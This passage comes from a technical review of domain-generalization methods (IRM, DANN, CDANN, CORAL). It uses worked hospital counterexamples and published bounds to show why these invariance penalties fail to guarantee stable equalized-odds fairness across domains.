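Two theoretical papers explain much of IRM's uneven record. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a simple model in which the label y is +1 or −1. Invariant features are normally distributed around y · μ_c, with the same μ_c in every domain. Environmental features, such as the background of a photo, are normally distributed around y · μ_e, and μ_e changes between domains. Suppose the input is a linear function of these features, there are d_e environmental features and E training domains, and data are unlimited.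 Then, apart from degenerate cases, the solution to IRM is the best classifier on the invariant features alone if and only if

E > d_e

With fewer domains, some combination of environmental features looks invariant. Take two hospitals and two environmental features, each with variance 1. In sick patients the features average 2 and 1 at the first hospital, and 1 and 2 at the second. In healthy patients the averages are the same but negative. Neither feature has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum does. It averages 3 in sick patients at both hospitals and has a variance of 2, so the best classifier gives it a weight of 2 × 3/2 = 3 at both. The sum therefore meets IRM's invariance condition, and IRM favors using it because it lowers the prediction loss. At a new hospital where both features average −1 in sick patients, the sum averages −2 and favors the wrong diagnosis. A third source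 hospital with averages of 1 and 0 would have ruled out the sum, because the best weight there is 1, and no other combination meets the condition at all three.

PACS leaves three source domains for training, which in this model is enough for two environmental features. Images presumably have many more. With 10 invariant and 100 environmental features, a developer would need 101 training domains, or 111 under the earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues.

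More domains may not help when the input is a non-linear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the source domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal invariant classifier on as few as four source examples in a million, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the sources, it matches ERM on nearly every example, and it is wrong more than 97% of the time if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it, but a low penalty on the source domains still guarantees little about accuracy in a distant target domain.

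### Zero penalty without invariance

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty can be zero for classifiers that rely on unstable features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports such classifiers in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with half the squared error as the loss. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Color agrees with it 80% of the time in one source domain, 75% in the other, and 10% in the target.

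| Classifier | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as originally defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero whenever the average of f² equals the average of Y · f in each domain, where f is the classifier's output. This is one equation per domain, while invariance requires the average of Y to match across domains at every value of the representation. If f changes sign when both inputs do, it is determined by two values, its output when shape and color both point to +1 and its output when shape points to +1 and color to −1. Four pairs of values solve the equations: (0, 0), the invariant answer (0.8, 0.8), and two that depend on color. The color-dependent pair (0.96, 0.29) has the lowest source loss of the four, so it is the IRMv1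 solution, and it relies on color even more than the ERM solution does.

Adding source domains doesn't remove this solution. Kamath and colleagues show that any two different domains of this kind already determine all four solutions, and IRMv1 still selects the same one as long as color agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in every added domain.

They also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST 100 times with random hyperparameters. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the target on the original version, but selecting a network by its source results would have picked one that did worse in the target than always outputting zero. This agrees with DomainBed, where IRM had an advantage only when validation used the target. IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well on a version built to match the failure above.

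Small samples and optimization problems can also make IRM fail. In another two-bit example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error, and with an unlimited penalty weight the only remaining solution was to always output zero. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 with its usual penalty ended at a loss of 0.69 on three classification tests, the same as predicting 50% every time. With a different optimization method enforcing the same constraint, IRMv1 reached 0.51 on one of these tests, compared with 1.16 for ERM. Some of IRM's poor results may therefore come from how people train it rather than from the idea of predictive invariance.

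### What an average accuracy leaves out

These benchmarks are good evidence that none of the four methods reliably improves on well-tuned ERM for the shifts tested, but weaker evidence that the methods are equivalent. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), which reports 540 DomainBed runs, makes the general point that an interval containing zero does not establish equal accuracy. The networks are also usually pretrained on other images, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that this may leak information about the supposedly unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that classifying cartoons after training on photos was a realistic task, and suggested using medical images from different hospitals instead.

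An average over target domains can hide low accuracy on one of them. In the DomainBed results that Yeom and colleagues reprint, ERM averages 85.5% on PACS, but its accuracy is 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches. *DGSAM* (2025) therefore reports the spread across target domains alongside the average.

Average accuracy can also hide losses for groups within a domain. If one group makes up 10% of the patients and its accuracy falls by 9 points, a gain of 1 point for everyone else leaves the average unchanged. In the test with uneven labels, IRM beat ERM by 0.5 points overall but was 1.3 points worse where there were no training images.

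Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so even separate accuracy figures for each group would not show whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds. For example, when Haupt and colleagues retrained the pneumonia detector, its accuracy rose for both sexes, and from 77.7% to 78.4% overall, but the gap in true positive rates widened.

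## Theory: why these invariances do not protect fairness

None of the four penalties uses the sensitive attribute. A representation can therefore satisfy all four conditions exactly while the classifier's errors fall on different groups in different domains. An example with a one-bit representation shows this.

### A counterexample with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals B and C diagnose a disease from a single binary feature Z, and predict disease whenever Z = 1. Each hospital has equal numbers of patients from group 0 and group 1, and half of each group has the disease. Hospital B images group 0 on a new scanner that always measures Z correctly, and group 1 on an old scanner that measures it incorrectly 20% of the time. Hospital C does the reverse.

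| | B, group 0 | B, group 1 | C, group 0 | C, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Z=1), sick patients | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| P(Z=1), healthy patients | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Error rate | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Among the sick patients at B, the two groups are equally large, so P(Z=1|Y=1) is the average of 1.0 and 0.8, which is 0.9. Among the healthy patients, P(Z=1|Y=0) is the average of 0.0 and 0.2, which is 0.1. At hospital C the two groups' values are swapped, so the averages are the same. Half of all patients are sick, so P(Z=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 at both hospitals, and the variance of this 0/1 feature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, a patient with Z = 1 is sick with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and a patient with Z = 0 is sick with probability 0.1.

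| Method | What has to match | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | P(Z=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CDANN | P(Z=1) among the sick; among the healthy | 0.9; 0.1 | 0.9; 0.1 |
| CORAL | Variance of Z (DomainBed adds the mean) | 0.25 (mean 0.5) | 0.25 (mean 0.5) |
| IRM | P(Y=1) when Z=1; when Z=0 | 0.9; 0.1 | 0.9; 0.1 |

All four penalties are zero, and the IRM condition holds in its strong form because P(Y|Z) is the same in hospitals B and C. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM's constraint as a proxy for this invariance, because the constraint can hold even when P(Y|Z) differs between domains, as long as the same values of Z make the label more likely than not in each. If the images contain no other useful information, Z also gives the lowest prediction loss available, so adding any of these penalties to ERM changes nothing.

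The classifier is 90% accurate at both hospitals, but at B it makes no errors in group 0 and misclassifies 20% of group 1. The groups' true positive rates differ by 20 points, and so do their false positive rates, so the equalized-odds gap is 40 points if the two differences are summed, or 20 if they are averaged. At C the gap is just as large but favors group 1. Pooling the two hospitals gives each group a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the pooled gap is zero, and a fairness penalty computed on pooled source data would also be zero.

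Measuring the gap at each source hospital separately would reveal the problem here, but not in general. Suppose that at hospital F, Z is right 90% of the time in both groups. F has the same P(Z), P(Z|Y), variance and P(Y|Z) as B. A developer who trains on several hospitals like F will find no gap in any of them, but the classifier will have a 40-point gap at B. This happens even though the invariances also hold at B, which training on source domains cannot guarantee.

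Two common checks would also fail to detect the problem. Demographic parity holds because the classifier flags 50% of each group at each hospital. And since papers usually report gaps as absolute values, the gap would be 40 points at both B and C, so transfer would look perfect even though the disadvantaged group has changed.

### Why the group differences cancel

The distribution of Z for a given label is an average over groups:

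P_D(Z|Y=y) = Σ_a P_D(A=a|Y=y) · P_D(Z|Y=y, A=a)

CDANN compares the left side across domains, while equalized odds depends on the separate terms on the right. Suppose the groups are equally large, and moving to a new domain changes their true positive rates by δ₀ and δ₁. Label-conditional invariance requires δ₀ + δ₁ = 0. The gap, measured as group 0's rate minus group 1's, changes by δ₀ − δ₁. From B to C, δ₀ is −0.2 and δ₁ is +0.2, so the sum is zero but the gap falls by 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2.

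A shift that lowers both groups' rates equally violates label-conditional invariance but does not change the gap between them. A shift that moves the rates in opposite directions changes the gap and can still satisfy the invariance.

The gap can be much larger when one group is small. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of sick patients overall, and a group makes up a share s of the sick. In the worst case, every missed patient is in that group, and the gap in true positive rates is 0.1/s, capped at 1. For two equal groups this is 0.2, so the numbers at B are already the worst possible. For a group that makes up 10% of patients it is 1. A classifier could be wrong about every member of that group, sick or healthy, and right about everyone else, and still be 90% accurate with the same P(Z|Y) as at hospital F.

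The weights in the average also matter. Pham and colleagues report that in their chest X-ray data, invariance of P(Z|Y) did not imply invariance of P(Z|Y,A), and they attribute this to a different mix of labels and sexes in each age band. The failure can also occur when the mixes are identical, as at hospitals B and C. But a difference in mix can create a further problem, because matching P(Z|Y) may then penalize a representation that is stable within each group. Suppose a third hospital has the same group-specific rates as B, but group 1 makes up only a quarter of its sick patients. Its P(Z=1|Y=1) is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, compared with 0.9 at B, so the CDANN penalty is no longer zero. Lowering group 1's rate at the third hospital from 0.8 to 0.6 would restore the match but double the gap between the groups there.

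There is a close parallel in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, describe a lending model that approves only men at one bank and only women at another. Men and women have the same approval rate overall, so the model is fair on the combined data but as unfair as it could be at each bank. They call this "Masked Disparity" and measure it by how many bits of information the model's decision carries about the applicant's sex. Here the decision carries 0 bits on the combined data and 1 bit, the maximum, once the bank is known.

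Their example concerns demographic parity, but they note that conditioning on the true label gives a version for equalized odds. Applying their analysis to hospitals B and C shows that the prediction carries 0 bits of information about a patient's group in the pooled data but about 0.11 bits within each hospital. Hamman and Dutta also show the reverse case. One bank has 90% female applicants and rejects everyone, while another has 90% male applicants and approves everyone. Each bank treats men and women alike, but the combined data show a large disparity. A fairness measure computed on pooled source data can therefore miss a gap that exists in every domain or report a gap that exists in none of them.

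### What marginal invariance can cost in accuracy

Matching P(Z) can also harm accuracy under label shift, as in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target. The minimum damage is easy to calculate for any two label frequencies. Let π_S and π_T be the frequencies of positive labels in the source and the target. If P(Z) is the same in both, the classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate q in both. In any domain, the error rate is at least the difference between the actual and the predicted frequency of positives, because

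|P(Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1)| = |E[Y − Ŷ]| ≤ E|Y − Ŷ| = error rate

Adding this up for the two domains gives

error_S + error_T ≥ |π_S − q| + |q − π_T| ≥ |π_S − π_T|

With frequencies of 50% and 90%, the two domains' error rates must sum to at least 40%, so at least one domain has an error rate of 20% or more, whatever network or classifier is used. Zhao and Gordon (2019) used the same short proof for two demographic groups instead of two domains in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) also discusses the version for groups.

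*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proved the case with no source error. In its example, half the source images and a quarter of the target images show dogs, and the rest show cats. A classifier that is perfect on the source and has the same P(Z) in both domains can be at most 75% accurate on the target.

The bound is tight, since two different classifiers reach it in the 50% and 90% example. One is perfect on the source and misclassifies 40% of patients on the target. The other labels 70% of patients positive in both domains and misclassifies 20% in each. In the domain with 90% positives, the second classifier's errors are all missed cases, and the bound does not determine which patients are missed. If the two groups have equal size and prevalence and every missed case belongs to group 1, the true positive rate is 56%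 for group 1 and 100% for group 0.

### How the published bounds compare

The two best-known lower bounds for this situation are much weaker. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between their distributions of Z. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes. Theorem 2 of Pham and colleagues has a fourth power instead. For one source domain, two labels and a loss of 1 per mistake, it reads

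error_S + error_T ≥ ⅛ · (d_Y − d_Z)⁴

For label frequencies of 50% and 90%, d_Y is 0.383. If the representations match perfectly, d_Z is zero and the bounds are 0.073 and 0.0027. The table also includes the cat and dog example and the shares of images without a finding in the Stanford and Boston X-ray collections.

| Frequency of positives in the two domains | Difference in frequency | Squared bound | Fourth-power bound |
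|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 0.40 | 0.073 | 0.0027 |
| 50% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.0003 |
| 10.0% and 39.8% | 0.298 | 0.045 | 0.0010 |

All three proofs go from the actual labels in one domain to the predictions there, then to the predictions in the other domain, and finally to that domain's actual labels. They differ in how they turn a mismatch between actual and predicted labels into an error rate. If 50% of the examples in a domain are positive and the classifier predicts 90%, the error rate there is at least 0.4. The lemma in Zhao and colleagues guarantees an error rate of only 0.147, the squared distance, and the one in Pham and colleagues only 0.022, the fourth power of the distance. Both proofs weaken the bound a little more when they add up the two domains.

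The fourth-power bound of 0.0027, about a quarter of a percentage point, greatly understates the error that matching P(Z) forces, since the true minimum is roughly 150 times larger. All three results are correct, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not necessarily the tightest. Their bounds also cover partial matching, as adversarial training shrinks d_Z, but so does the simple bound. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two distributions of Z, the errors must still sum to at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

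Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on three digit datasets with different label frequencies. In all four source–target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, although a decline during long training can have other causes.

### When matching P(Z) is harmless

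Equal label frequencies remove the lower bound but do not make matching safe. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target inputs between 1 and 2. Inputs between −½ and 1½ are positive, so half of each domain is positive and a single rule labels both perfectly. Suppose g adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so the distributions match perfectly, but values above ½ are positive in the source and negative in the target. Any classifier on Z is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so the two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source misclassifies every target input. With labels from both domains, the prediction loss would rule out this g, but a developer has no labels for an unseen target.

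An upper bound in the same paper, applied to Z, limits the target error to the sum of three terms: the source error, a distance between the two domains' distributions of Z, and the average difference between their values of P(Y=1|Z). Matching P(Z) removes only the second term. It is harmless to accuracy if P(Y|Z) also agrees, because the joint distribution of Z and Y is then the same in both domains and every classifier on Z has the same error rate in both. P(Z) and P(Y|Z) can both match only if the two domains have equal label frequencies. Agreement in P(Y|X) is not enough, because the mapping from X to Z can destroy it, as in the example.

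Whether such a representation exists depends partly on the task's causal structure. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider shifts in which causal relationships stay fixed but the association between the label and some nuisance factor changes. The appropriate constraint depends on which distribution of the stable part of the input, the part unaffected by the nuisance factor, is the same in every domain. When the task is to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful and the nuisance factor is the writer's mood, the marginal distribution is the same, so matching P(Z) is appropriate. When the task is to screen retinal photos for diabetic eye disease, the disease and the room lighting both affect the photo, and the stable part has the same distribution only within each label. Matching P(Z) is then appropriate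 only if the disease is equally common at every clinic. The same plausibly holds for chest X-rays.

A looser form of matching can avoid the errors that exact matching causes under label shift. Wu and colleagues require only that each value of Z be at most a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source. For a source with 50% positives and a target with 90%, a limit of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times is loose enough to allow a perfect classifier in both. They warn that other representations within the same limit may still lead to poor predictions.

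CDANN's condition, by contrast, allows a perfect classifier whatever the label frequencies are. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, the source and target error rates sum to at most twice the source error rate of the worst-predicted label. At hospitals B and C, the classifier is wrong about 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the limit is 0.2. The error rate at each hospital is 0.1, so their sum equals the limit, but all the errors at each hospital still fall on one group.

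### Whether such cases are common

The counterexample proves that the four conditions do not imply a stable fairness gap, but it does not show how often training produces an unstable one. The numbers at B and C were chosen to cancel exactly. In a real network, the changes would have to cancel across the whole distribution of Z, which has 512 dimensions in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. Some shifts, such as the prevalence shifts that Asiaee and Aryan study, cannot produce the problem. More generally, the counterexample cannot occur if the representation has the same distribution in every domain for each pair of label and group.

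Harm doesn't require exact cancellation. Any change that brings the pooled distributions closer together lowers the penalties, even if it moves the groups apart. A shift that mainly affects a small group also barely alters the pooled distribution, so it adds little to the penalty.

Real shifts sometimes affect groups in opposite ways. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and the better-served groups in the cardiac ones, a partial version of the move from B to C. Their skin-disease model resembles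 the move from F to B, since its largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 points on American patients to 12.86 on Colombian ones. These results show that such shifts occur in medicine, but neither model had an invariance penalty, so the results don't show whether DANN, CDANN, CORAL or IRM would have reduced the harm.

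## Theory: what invariance given label and group guarantees and requires

Equalized odds compares error rates within cells, which are combinations of label and group, such as sick women or healthy men. If P(Z|Y,A), the distribution of Z in each cell, is the same in every domain, a classifier on Z has the same error rates within each cell in every domain. Hospitals B and C violate this condition because Z is right for every group 0 patient at B but for only 80% of group 0 patients at C. Pham and colleagues proved two theorems about the condition. Theorem 3 bounds the fairness gap in any target domain, and Theorem 4 describes a case in which the gap transfers exactly.

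### A bound on the gap in an unseen domain

Let f(X) be the probability of disease that the classifier gives to input X. For each label, take the absolute difference between the two groups' average values of f. The sum of these two differences is gap_D, the equalized-odds gap in domain D. For N source domains and a target T, Theorem 3 is

gap_T ≤ (1/N) · Σ_i gap_i
+ √2 · min_i Σ_{y,a} d(P_T(X|y,a), P_i(X|y,a))
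+ √2 · max_{i,j} Σ_{y,a} d(P_i(Z|y,a), P_j(Z|y,a))

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the sums over y and a cover the four cells.

The first line is the average source gap, which a developer can measure and shrink with a fairness penalty. The second line is the target distance, which measures, cell by cell, how far the target's inputs are from those of the closest source domain. Training can't change it, because it depends on X, not Z, and a developer can't measure it without target data. The third line is the source disagreement, which compares P(Z|Y,A) in the two source domains that differ most. It depends on the network g and is zero exactly when P(Z|Y,A) is the same in all source domains. For equal opportunity, the bound uses only the two cells with Y = 1.

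The proof starts with a single cell, where the average of f can differ between two domains by at most √2 times the distance d between their distributions, because f lies between 0 and 1. Adding up these limits over the four cells limits how much the gap can change between the target and any one source domain. Pham and colleagues average this limit over the source domains, then use the triangle inequality to bound the distance from the target to source i by the distance from the target to its closest source plus the distance from that source to source i. These distances are all between distributions of Z. Turning X into Z can't increase a distance, so they can replace Z with X in the distance from the target to its closest source.

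That last replacement can make the bound much weaker. Suppose a new scanner prints a mark in the corner of every image. The input distance is 1 in all four cells, and the target distance is 4√2, or about 5.7, even though the gap can never exceed 2. A network that ignores the mark might not be affected.

Even without such a mark, the bound is loose. If hospital F, where Z is right 90% of the time in both groups, is the only source and hospital B is the target, the source gap and the source disagreement are both zero. If the images contain nothing but Z, the distance is 0.23 in the two cells where Z becomes always right and 0.12 in the two where it becomes right 80% of the time. The bound is therefore 0.98, while the true gap at B is 0.40. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, would give a tighter bound here. It is 0.1 in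 each of the four cells, which adds up to exactly 0.40.

With B and C as the sources, the source disagreement alone is 1.86 and the whole bound is at least 2.26, so the bound doesn't rule out any value of the gap. Theorem 3 is more useful for deciding what training should minimize than for certifying a particular classifier. A large bound also doesn't prove that the gap is large, because a shift that hurts both groups equally changes P(Z|Y,A) but not the gap. The condition is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

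Adding source domains can raise or lower the bound. The target distance falls or stays the same, because a new source may be closer to the target than the existing ones, but for a given network the source disagreement rises or stays the same, because there are more pairs to compare. Pham and colleagues suggest this as one reason why more source domains did not always help in their experiments.

Schumann and colleagues had proved a similar bound on the target gap for domain adaptation in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*. The bound combines the source gap, a distance between source and target for each relevant cell, the errors of the best single classifier for both domains, and an allowance for sampling error. Each distance reflects how well a classifier can tell source examples from target examples within a cell, so estimating it requires target data with labels and groups.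 Every cell counts equally, however few people it contains, whereas a small group may have little effect on a distance between whole domains.

In a synthetic test in the same paper, the source data had 900 examples from a majority group and 100 from a minority. In the target data, the majority stayed the same, but the minority's positive and negative examples swapped places. A linear classifier trained on the source had a false positive rate on the target close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority.

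For a linear classifier on two features, with 1,000 examples per cell and 95% confidence, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 1.8, even though the gap in false positive rates can't exceed 1. The paper leaves this allowance out when it compares the bound with measured gaps.

### Exact transfer to mixtures of the source domains

Theorem 4 concerns targets that are mixtures of the source domains, where each patient comes from source domain i with probability π_i. If P(Z|Y,A) is the same in all source domains, the equalized-odds gap in the target equals the gap in every source domain.

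To prove this, let Q_{y,a} be the shared distribution of Z in the cell with label y and group a. Some fraction w_i(y,a) of the target's patients in that cell come from source i. This fraction can vary by cell, because a hospital with many sick women supplies more of the target's sick women. Then

P_T(Z|y,a) = Σ_i w_i(y,a) · P_i(Z|y,a) = Q_{y,a} · Σ_i w_i(y,a) = Q_{y,a}

The fractions add up to 1, so they drop out. The target has the same distribution of Z in every cell as the sources, so the classifier h produces the same distribution of predictions. Every true and false positive rate is therefore the same in the target, and so is any gap calculated from them. The published proof uses π_i in every cell instead of w_i(y,a), which doesn't affect the result because the weights cancel.

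The set of mixtures is very narrow. A new hospital belongs to it only if its data look like a random draw from the source hospitals' data, so a hospital with a scanner that no source hospital uses is outside the set. The targets in the experiments by Pham and colleagues are also outside it. No mixture of upright images and images rotated by up to 45 degrees contains an image rotated by 60 degrees, and X-rays of patients over 80 are almost certainly not a mixture of X-rays from younger age bands. Theorem 4 therefore doesn't predict exact transfer in either experiment. Only Theorem 3 applies, and its target distance isn't known in advance.

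The proof covers somewhat more cases than the theorem because it doesn't require the fractions in different cells to come from a single set of π_i. The target may have a different share of women, or a different prevalence in each group, as long as its inputs within each cell are a mixture of the source inputs for that cell. Exact transfer of accuracy is more demanding, since Pham and colleagues' result requires equal label frequencies in all source domains as well as the same P(Z|Y).

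A representation that meets the condition always exists, but it may be useless. Pham and colleagues point out that Z can be random noise, unrelated to the label, the group or the domain. The gap is then zero in every domain, because the classifier's predictions depend on neither the image nor the group.

Hospitals B and C show how much the condition can reduce accuracy. If the image contains only the original yes-or-no reading, any feature that g computes from it, even with added randomness, must be unrelated to the reading to meet the condition. Otherwise the feature's distribution among group 0's sick patients would differ between B and C. Accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 50%. If the image also shows which scanner took it, g can do better by randomly flipping 20% of the new scanner's readings. Every cell at both hospitals then has an error rate of 20%, so the condition holds and the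 gap is zero. But accuracy is still only 80%, and the flipping harms patients on the new scanner without helping anyone on the old one.

### Neither condition implies the other

Invariance of P(Z|Y,A) is stronger than CDANN's condition in that it compares four distributions instead of two, but it doesn't imply CDANN's condition, because P(Z|Y) also depends on the mix of groups. For example, P(Z=1|Y=1,A) could be 0.9 for group 0 and 0.7 for group 1 at two hospitals. If group 1 makes up 50% of sick patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second, P(Z=1|Y=1) is 0.80 at the first and 0.88 at the second. CDANN would penalize this representation, even though the gap in true positive rates transfers, staying at 20 points. The reverse happens at hospitals B and C, where CDANN's condition holds but P(Z|Y,A) changes.

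The two conditions can hold together in this situation, but only if the groups look alike. Let s_1 and s_2 be group 1's share of the patients with label y at the two hospitals. If P(Z|Y,A) is the same at both,

P_1(Z|y) − P_2(Z|y) = (s_1 − s_2) · [P(Z|y,A=1) − P(Z|y,A=0)]

When the shares differ, the left side is zero only if the bracket is zero. If the bracket is zero for both labels, Z has the same distribution in both groups within each label, and every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds. Pham and colleagues train for both conditions together, on data where the mix of labels and sexes varies by age band. Their invariance penalty therefore also pushes toward equalized odds, even without a separate fairness penalty.

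### CDANN's condition plus fairness within every domain

One can also make P(Z|Y,A) invariant without comparing it across domains directly. If P(Z|Y) is the same in every source domain, and both groups have the same distribution of Z within each label in each of those domains, then P_D(Z|y,a) = P_D(Z|y), which is the same for every source domain D.

Lian and colleagues give a version that also covers approximate invariance. It uses mutual information, written I(U;V), which measures how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about U and is zero only when the two are independent. Their result is

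I(D;Ŷ|Y,A) ≤ I(D;Ŷ|Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y,D)

The left side is the information that predictions carry about the domain within each cell. On the right are the information about the domain within each label, which CDANN's condition makes zero, and the information about the group within each label and domain, which equalized odds makes zero. The proof in Lian and colleagues splits the information that predictions carry about D and A together in two ways:

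I(D;Ŷ|Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y,D) = I(A;Ŷ|Y) + I(D;Ŷ|Y,A)

Dropping I(A;Ŷ|Y), which can't be negative, gives the inequality. If both quantities on its right are at most ε, predictions carry at most 2ε of information about the domain within cells. At hospitals B and C, predictions carry 0 bits about the domain within labels and 0.11 bits about the group within each hospital. They carry 0.11 bits about the domain within cells, so the inequality holds with equality.

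The fairness requirement has to hold inside each source domain, since B and C have no gap when pooled. But fairness inside each domain isn't enough without invariance. Hamman and Dutta's example of two banks shows this for demographic parity, and it can also happen with equalized odds. Suppose two source hospitals have the same proportion of sick patients, and the true positive rate is 90% for both sexes at the first and 50% for both at the second. If men make up 90% of sick patients at the first and 10% at the second, an even mixture of the two has a true positive rate of 86% for men and 54% for women, a gap of 32 points.

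### The mutual-information bound

Lian and colleagues also bound the target gap. Their gap is averaged, so it can't exceed 1. For two labels and two groups, the bound is

gap_T ≤ √(2 · I(A;Ŷ|Y,D)) / (4m)
+ ½ · Σ_{y,a} TV(P_T(X|y,a), P(X|y,a))
+ √(2 · I(D;Ŷ|Y,A)) / (4m)

TV is total variation, P(X|y,a) describes the combined source data, information is measured in nats, and m is the share of the data in the rarest cell. The first line replaces the measured source gap with the information that predictions carry about the group. The second line is again a target distance that training can't change, and the third replaces the source disagreement.

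Dividing by m makes the bound very sensitive to small groups. If the rarest cell contains 1% of the data, each information term exceeds 1 when its information is above 0.0008 nats (about 0.001 bits).

The published theorem computes m from the pooled source data, and the resulting bound can fail. Suppose one source hospital has 99.9% men, another of the same size has 99.9% women, and half of each sex is sick at both. A classifier flags every man and no woman, so the gap is 1 everywhere. Within each hospital, predictions carry little information about sex because nearly all patients have the same sex. Each cell makes up 25% of the pooled data, so the published formula gives a bound of 0.13 for any target with the same inputs in each cell. The error in the proof is that it weights the source domains differently for different groups when it averages over them. The bound becomes valid if m is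 the smallest share of any cell within any single source domain. In this example, that makes m 0.0005 and the bound 63, which is true but uninformative.

The two versions of m agree when groups are spread evenly across domains. With B and C as sources and B as the target, the bound is 0.39 + 0.20 + 0.39, or about 0.97 (the terms shown are rounded). Theorem 3's bound, halved to put it on the same scale, is 1.13, or 0.97 with natural logarithms, which its proof allows. Both bounds are far above the true averaged gap of 0.20.

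Lian and colleagues criticize Theorem 3 for covering only two labels and two groups, and for comparing average predictions when equalized odds concerns whole distributions. The point about averages is correct for predicted probabilities. Suppose every sick man gets a probability of 0.5, while half of sick women get 0.2 and half get 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 flags none of the sick men and half of the sick women.

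However, the criticism doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions. The average of a 0/1 prediction is the rate of positive predictions, which determines its whole distribution, and the total variation between two groups is the difference in their rates. Also, only Theorem 3's measure of the gap uses averages. The theorem's recommended condition concerns the full distribution of Z in each cell, and Theorem 4 holds for any distance between the groups' predictions. Pham and colleagues also evaluated their classifiers with the earth mover's distance, which compares whole distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other.

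Lian and colleagues also object that the number of distributions to match grows with the number of labels, groups and domains. Mutual information combines these comparisons into a single number, which can simplify training. But estimating I(D;Ŷ|Y,A) reliably still requires examples from every combination of domain, label and group.

### What the condition requires

The first requirement is group labels in every source domain. A hospital that doesn't record race can't contribute to a comparison of P(Z|Y,A) by race, and if hospitals define racial groups differently, the comparison would be between different populations. Lian and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensitive attribute and its groups are the same in the sources and the target. The trained classifier doesn't need a patient's group, because g takes only X as input.

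Every domain also needs enough examples of each combination of label and group. Three hospitals, two labels and two groups make 12 cells. The edema experiment by Pham and colleagues, with four source domains and four age groups, has 32. Suppose three hospitals of equal size together supply 10,000 patients, 5% of patients have the disease and 10% belong to the smaller group. If the disease is equally common in both groups, each hospital has about 17 sick patients from the smaller group. For a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error in such a cell is about 10 percentage points. A developer could easily miss a real difference between hospitals, or train the network to remove one that is only noise.

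Finally, the target has to be close to the source domains in each cell. Source data can't confirm this, because the developer has never observed the target distribution. Leaving out each source domain in turn and testing on it gives some indication, but only for the kinds of difference that already exist among the sources.

### When the prevalence changes within groups

Some shifts don't require an invariance penalty. In the prevalence shifts that Asiaee and Aryan study, P(X|Y,A) stays the same, so every function of X has the same distribution within each combination of label and group, and equalized odds carries over. This is Theorem 4's argument with a single source domain and Z = X, so it also covers a classifier trained by ERM. CDANN may be counterproductive here, because if the disease becomes more common among women only, women's share of sick patients rises and P(Z|Y) can change, as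 it did from 0.80 to 0.88 above.

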